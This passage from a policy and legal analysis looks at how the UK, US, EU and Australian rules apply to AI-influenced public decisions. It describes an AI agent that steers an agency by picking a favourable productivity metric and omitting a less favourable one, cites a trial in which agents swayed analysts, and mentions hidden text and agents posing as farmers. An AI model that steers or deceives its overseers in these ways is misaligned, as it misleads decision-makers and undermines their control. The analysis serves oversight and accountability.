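The UK government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, gives civil servants ten principles. One calls for meaningful human control at the right stages, with people validating high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. This principle is broader than many laws because it covers decisions influenced by AI as well as automated ones. However, the playbook is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself unlawful. Central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public.

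The US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. A system can count as high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give affected people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. An AI-written evaluation of a programme would often fall outside these rules, since its effect on any individual's rights is indirect.

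A second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers only some leans. It implements a presidential order under which the government should buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can show their compliance by disclosing, for example, the model's standing instructions, and a city could usefully ask its own suppliers for the same disclosure. The rule does not cover unintended leans. The order also gives examples of what it considers ideological, including ideas about diversity and equity, so the government's own politics affect which leans count.

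### Deciding for oneself and giving reasons

Long before AI, judges dealt with officials who let others decide for them. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), an English minister refused permission to extract gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court overturned the refusal because he had in effect let a colleague decide. An official who always approves an AI system's recommendations is in a similar position, although a claimant would have to prove that the official never used her own judgement.

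Courts have also overturned decisions because the decision-maker overlooked something. In *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister had approved an Aboriginal land claim without knowing how badly it would affect a mining company, because his department's summary left out the company's submissions. He had relied on his staff in good faith, but the High Court held the decision invalid because the law required him to consider that effect. In *State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court overturned an agency's withdrawal of a car safety rule, partly because the agency had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. AI-written summaries and lists of options can have the same kinds of omissions. However, both cases involved something the decision-maker had to consider, and judges generally let agencies choose between two defensible statistical methods.

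Public bodies may also have to investigate their software. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had never tried to find out whether its facial recognition system was biased by race or sex. The supplier's wish to keep its training data secret did not excuse the force. The ruling rested on equality law, so it offers little help to groups like sports clubs or bereavement groups that are not treated differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex.

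EU institutions must give reasons for their decisions, and American agencies must give reasoned explanations that courts can review. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though many statutes and court rulings require them in particular cases. These duties help a parent who wants to know why an after-school programme lost its funding. They are much less useful for detecting AI influence, because a language model can also write the reasons, as the agents in Anthropic's trial did.

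European data protection law comes closest to recognising real authority, meaning actual control over a decision rather than the formal right to make it. Individuals have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself such a decision if the bank relied on it heavily, even though the bank had the formal right to decide. The rule protects only individuals, however, and only from decisions about them.

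### Judges and company directors

England's judiciary tells judges in its guidance on AI that they are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. It accepts AI for tasks such as summarising but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis. The October 2025 version also warns about instructions hidden in white text. In the United States, interim guidance for the federal courts from July 2025 cautions judges against delegating their core functions. That month, two federal judges withdrew orders containing errors caused by staff members' use of AI. The EU will treat systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law as high-risk from December 2027.

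Australian law presumes that a company director's reliance on advice is reasonable if the advice came from a suitable employee, professional adviser, fellow director or board committee, and if the director assessed it independently and in good faith. Software is not on that list, so a director who relies directly on an AI system probably has to show that doing so was reasonable. The presumption may apply if a manager checks the AI system's analysis and adopts it as his own, but the director must still assess it independently. In the *Centro* case of 2011, an Australian court found that directors had breached their duty by approving accounts that misclassified large short-term debts, even though management had prepared the accounts and auditors had reviewed them.

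The Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI* asks how a director could show that an agent's decisions were reasonable, lawful and in line with what the organisation intended. Board minutes alone can't show that. The paper is professional advice with no legal force. One of its sponsors sells governance software, so a board might discount its emphasis on frameworks a little.

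When agents from several organisations interact, perhaps no single organisation can produce such evidence. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. A city whose agent negotiates with bidders' agents by email is in the third situation. If the city moved the exchanges to a procurement platform, it could set conditions for everyone and exclude those who broke them. The study focuses on interactions between agents and makes no policy recommendations, so it does not address who should protect the official who makes the final decision.

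### One steered decision

Suppose an agency in an EU country is allowed to extend its farm advice programme if the programme raises productivity by at least 3.5%. The agency's AI agent proposes measuring productivity as harvest per hectare, which gives an increase of 3.8%, and doesn't mention that harvest per unit of input would give 2.9%. An analyst adopts the proposal, and the board extends the programme.

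The agency has probably broken few rules. The ban on manipulation doesn't apply, because nobody suffered significant harm. The oversight duties have not yet taken effect and probably would not cover this kind of analysis. If the agency has done nothing to teach its staff about AI, it has breached Article 4. Under public law, a claimant would have to show that the board was required to consider the other measure, or that it left the decision to the system. Neither would be easy to prove if the board read and discussed the analysis.

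Whether anyone else is responsible depends on where the lean came from.

| Origin of the influence | Who may be liable | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| A lean that nobody chose | Perhaps nobody | An auditor who repeats the analysis with other methods |
| A supplier's concealed instruction | The supplier, for breach of contract and possibly fraud | Someone who obtains the standing instructions |
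| Text that a beneficiary hid in its report | The beneficiary, for fraud or breach of its grant conditions | An official who opens the original file |
| An outside agent posing as several farmers | Whoever runs it, for fraud; perhaps also its supplier, if it hid that it was an AI | Staff who check the farmers' identities |

A supplier may not know that its system leans towards certain outcomes. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study from Queen Mary University of London with funding from Microsoft, explain that the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the agency knows how it uses the model but not the weaknesses. They would keep the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible and expect it to prevent rubber-stamping through training and procedures. They would also hold suppliers responsible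 for risks they helped to create. Microsoft sells such systems, although the proposal would add to suppliers' duties.

An investigator with legal powers could get access to the supplier's records. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises systems whose supplier, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It can demand information, carry out inspections and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. National authorities supervise most other systems and the agency itself. But these powers are for enforcing the Act, so the regulator has little reason to use them when a lean breaks no provision. A national audit office or a journalist with a freedom-of-information request is more likely to uncover the lean, if the agency kept the conversation with its agent. The Act does not require the agency to keep it for a system that is not high-risk.

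The simplest remedy is for the agency to rerun the analysis and reconsider its decision. It may not be free to withdraw money it has already promised to farms, but it can correct the next decision. A court could also overturn the extension if someone with enough of an interest sued, such as a rival programme that lost its budget. That can be hard. In England, for example, claimants must normally act promptly and within three months, but they may not learn about the steering until much later. The court must also usually refuse a remedy if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the error.

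Anthropic's trial gives a rough idea of how that test might turn out. Analysts recommended extending the programme to all farms 54% of the time when their agent argued for it and 36% when it argued for something else. If a neutral agent would have produced a rate halfway between, 45%, then steering caused at least 9 of every 54 recommendations made when the agent argued for extension, or one in six. Up to five in six would then have happened anyway, and a judge could well find it "highly likely" that a given recommendation was one of them. The 18-point gap between the two rates may be due to chance.

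An agency manipulated by an AI system would depend mainly on its contract for compensation. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals for injury, damage to property or loss of data, so they wouldn't cover an agency that spent its budget badly. If the contract doesn't require the supplier to disclose interests and standing instructions, the agency may have no claim even after it discovers the manipulation.
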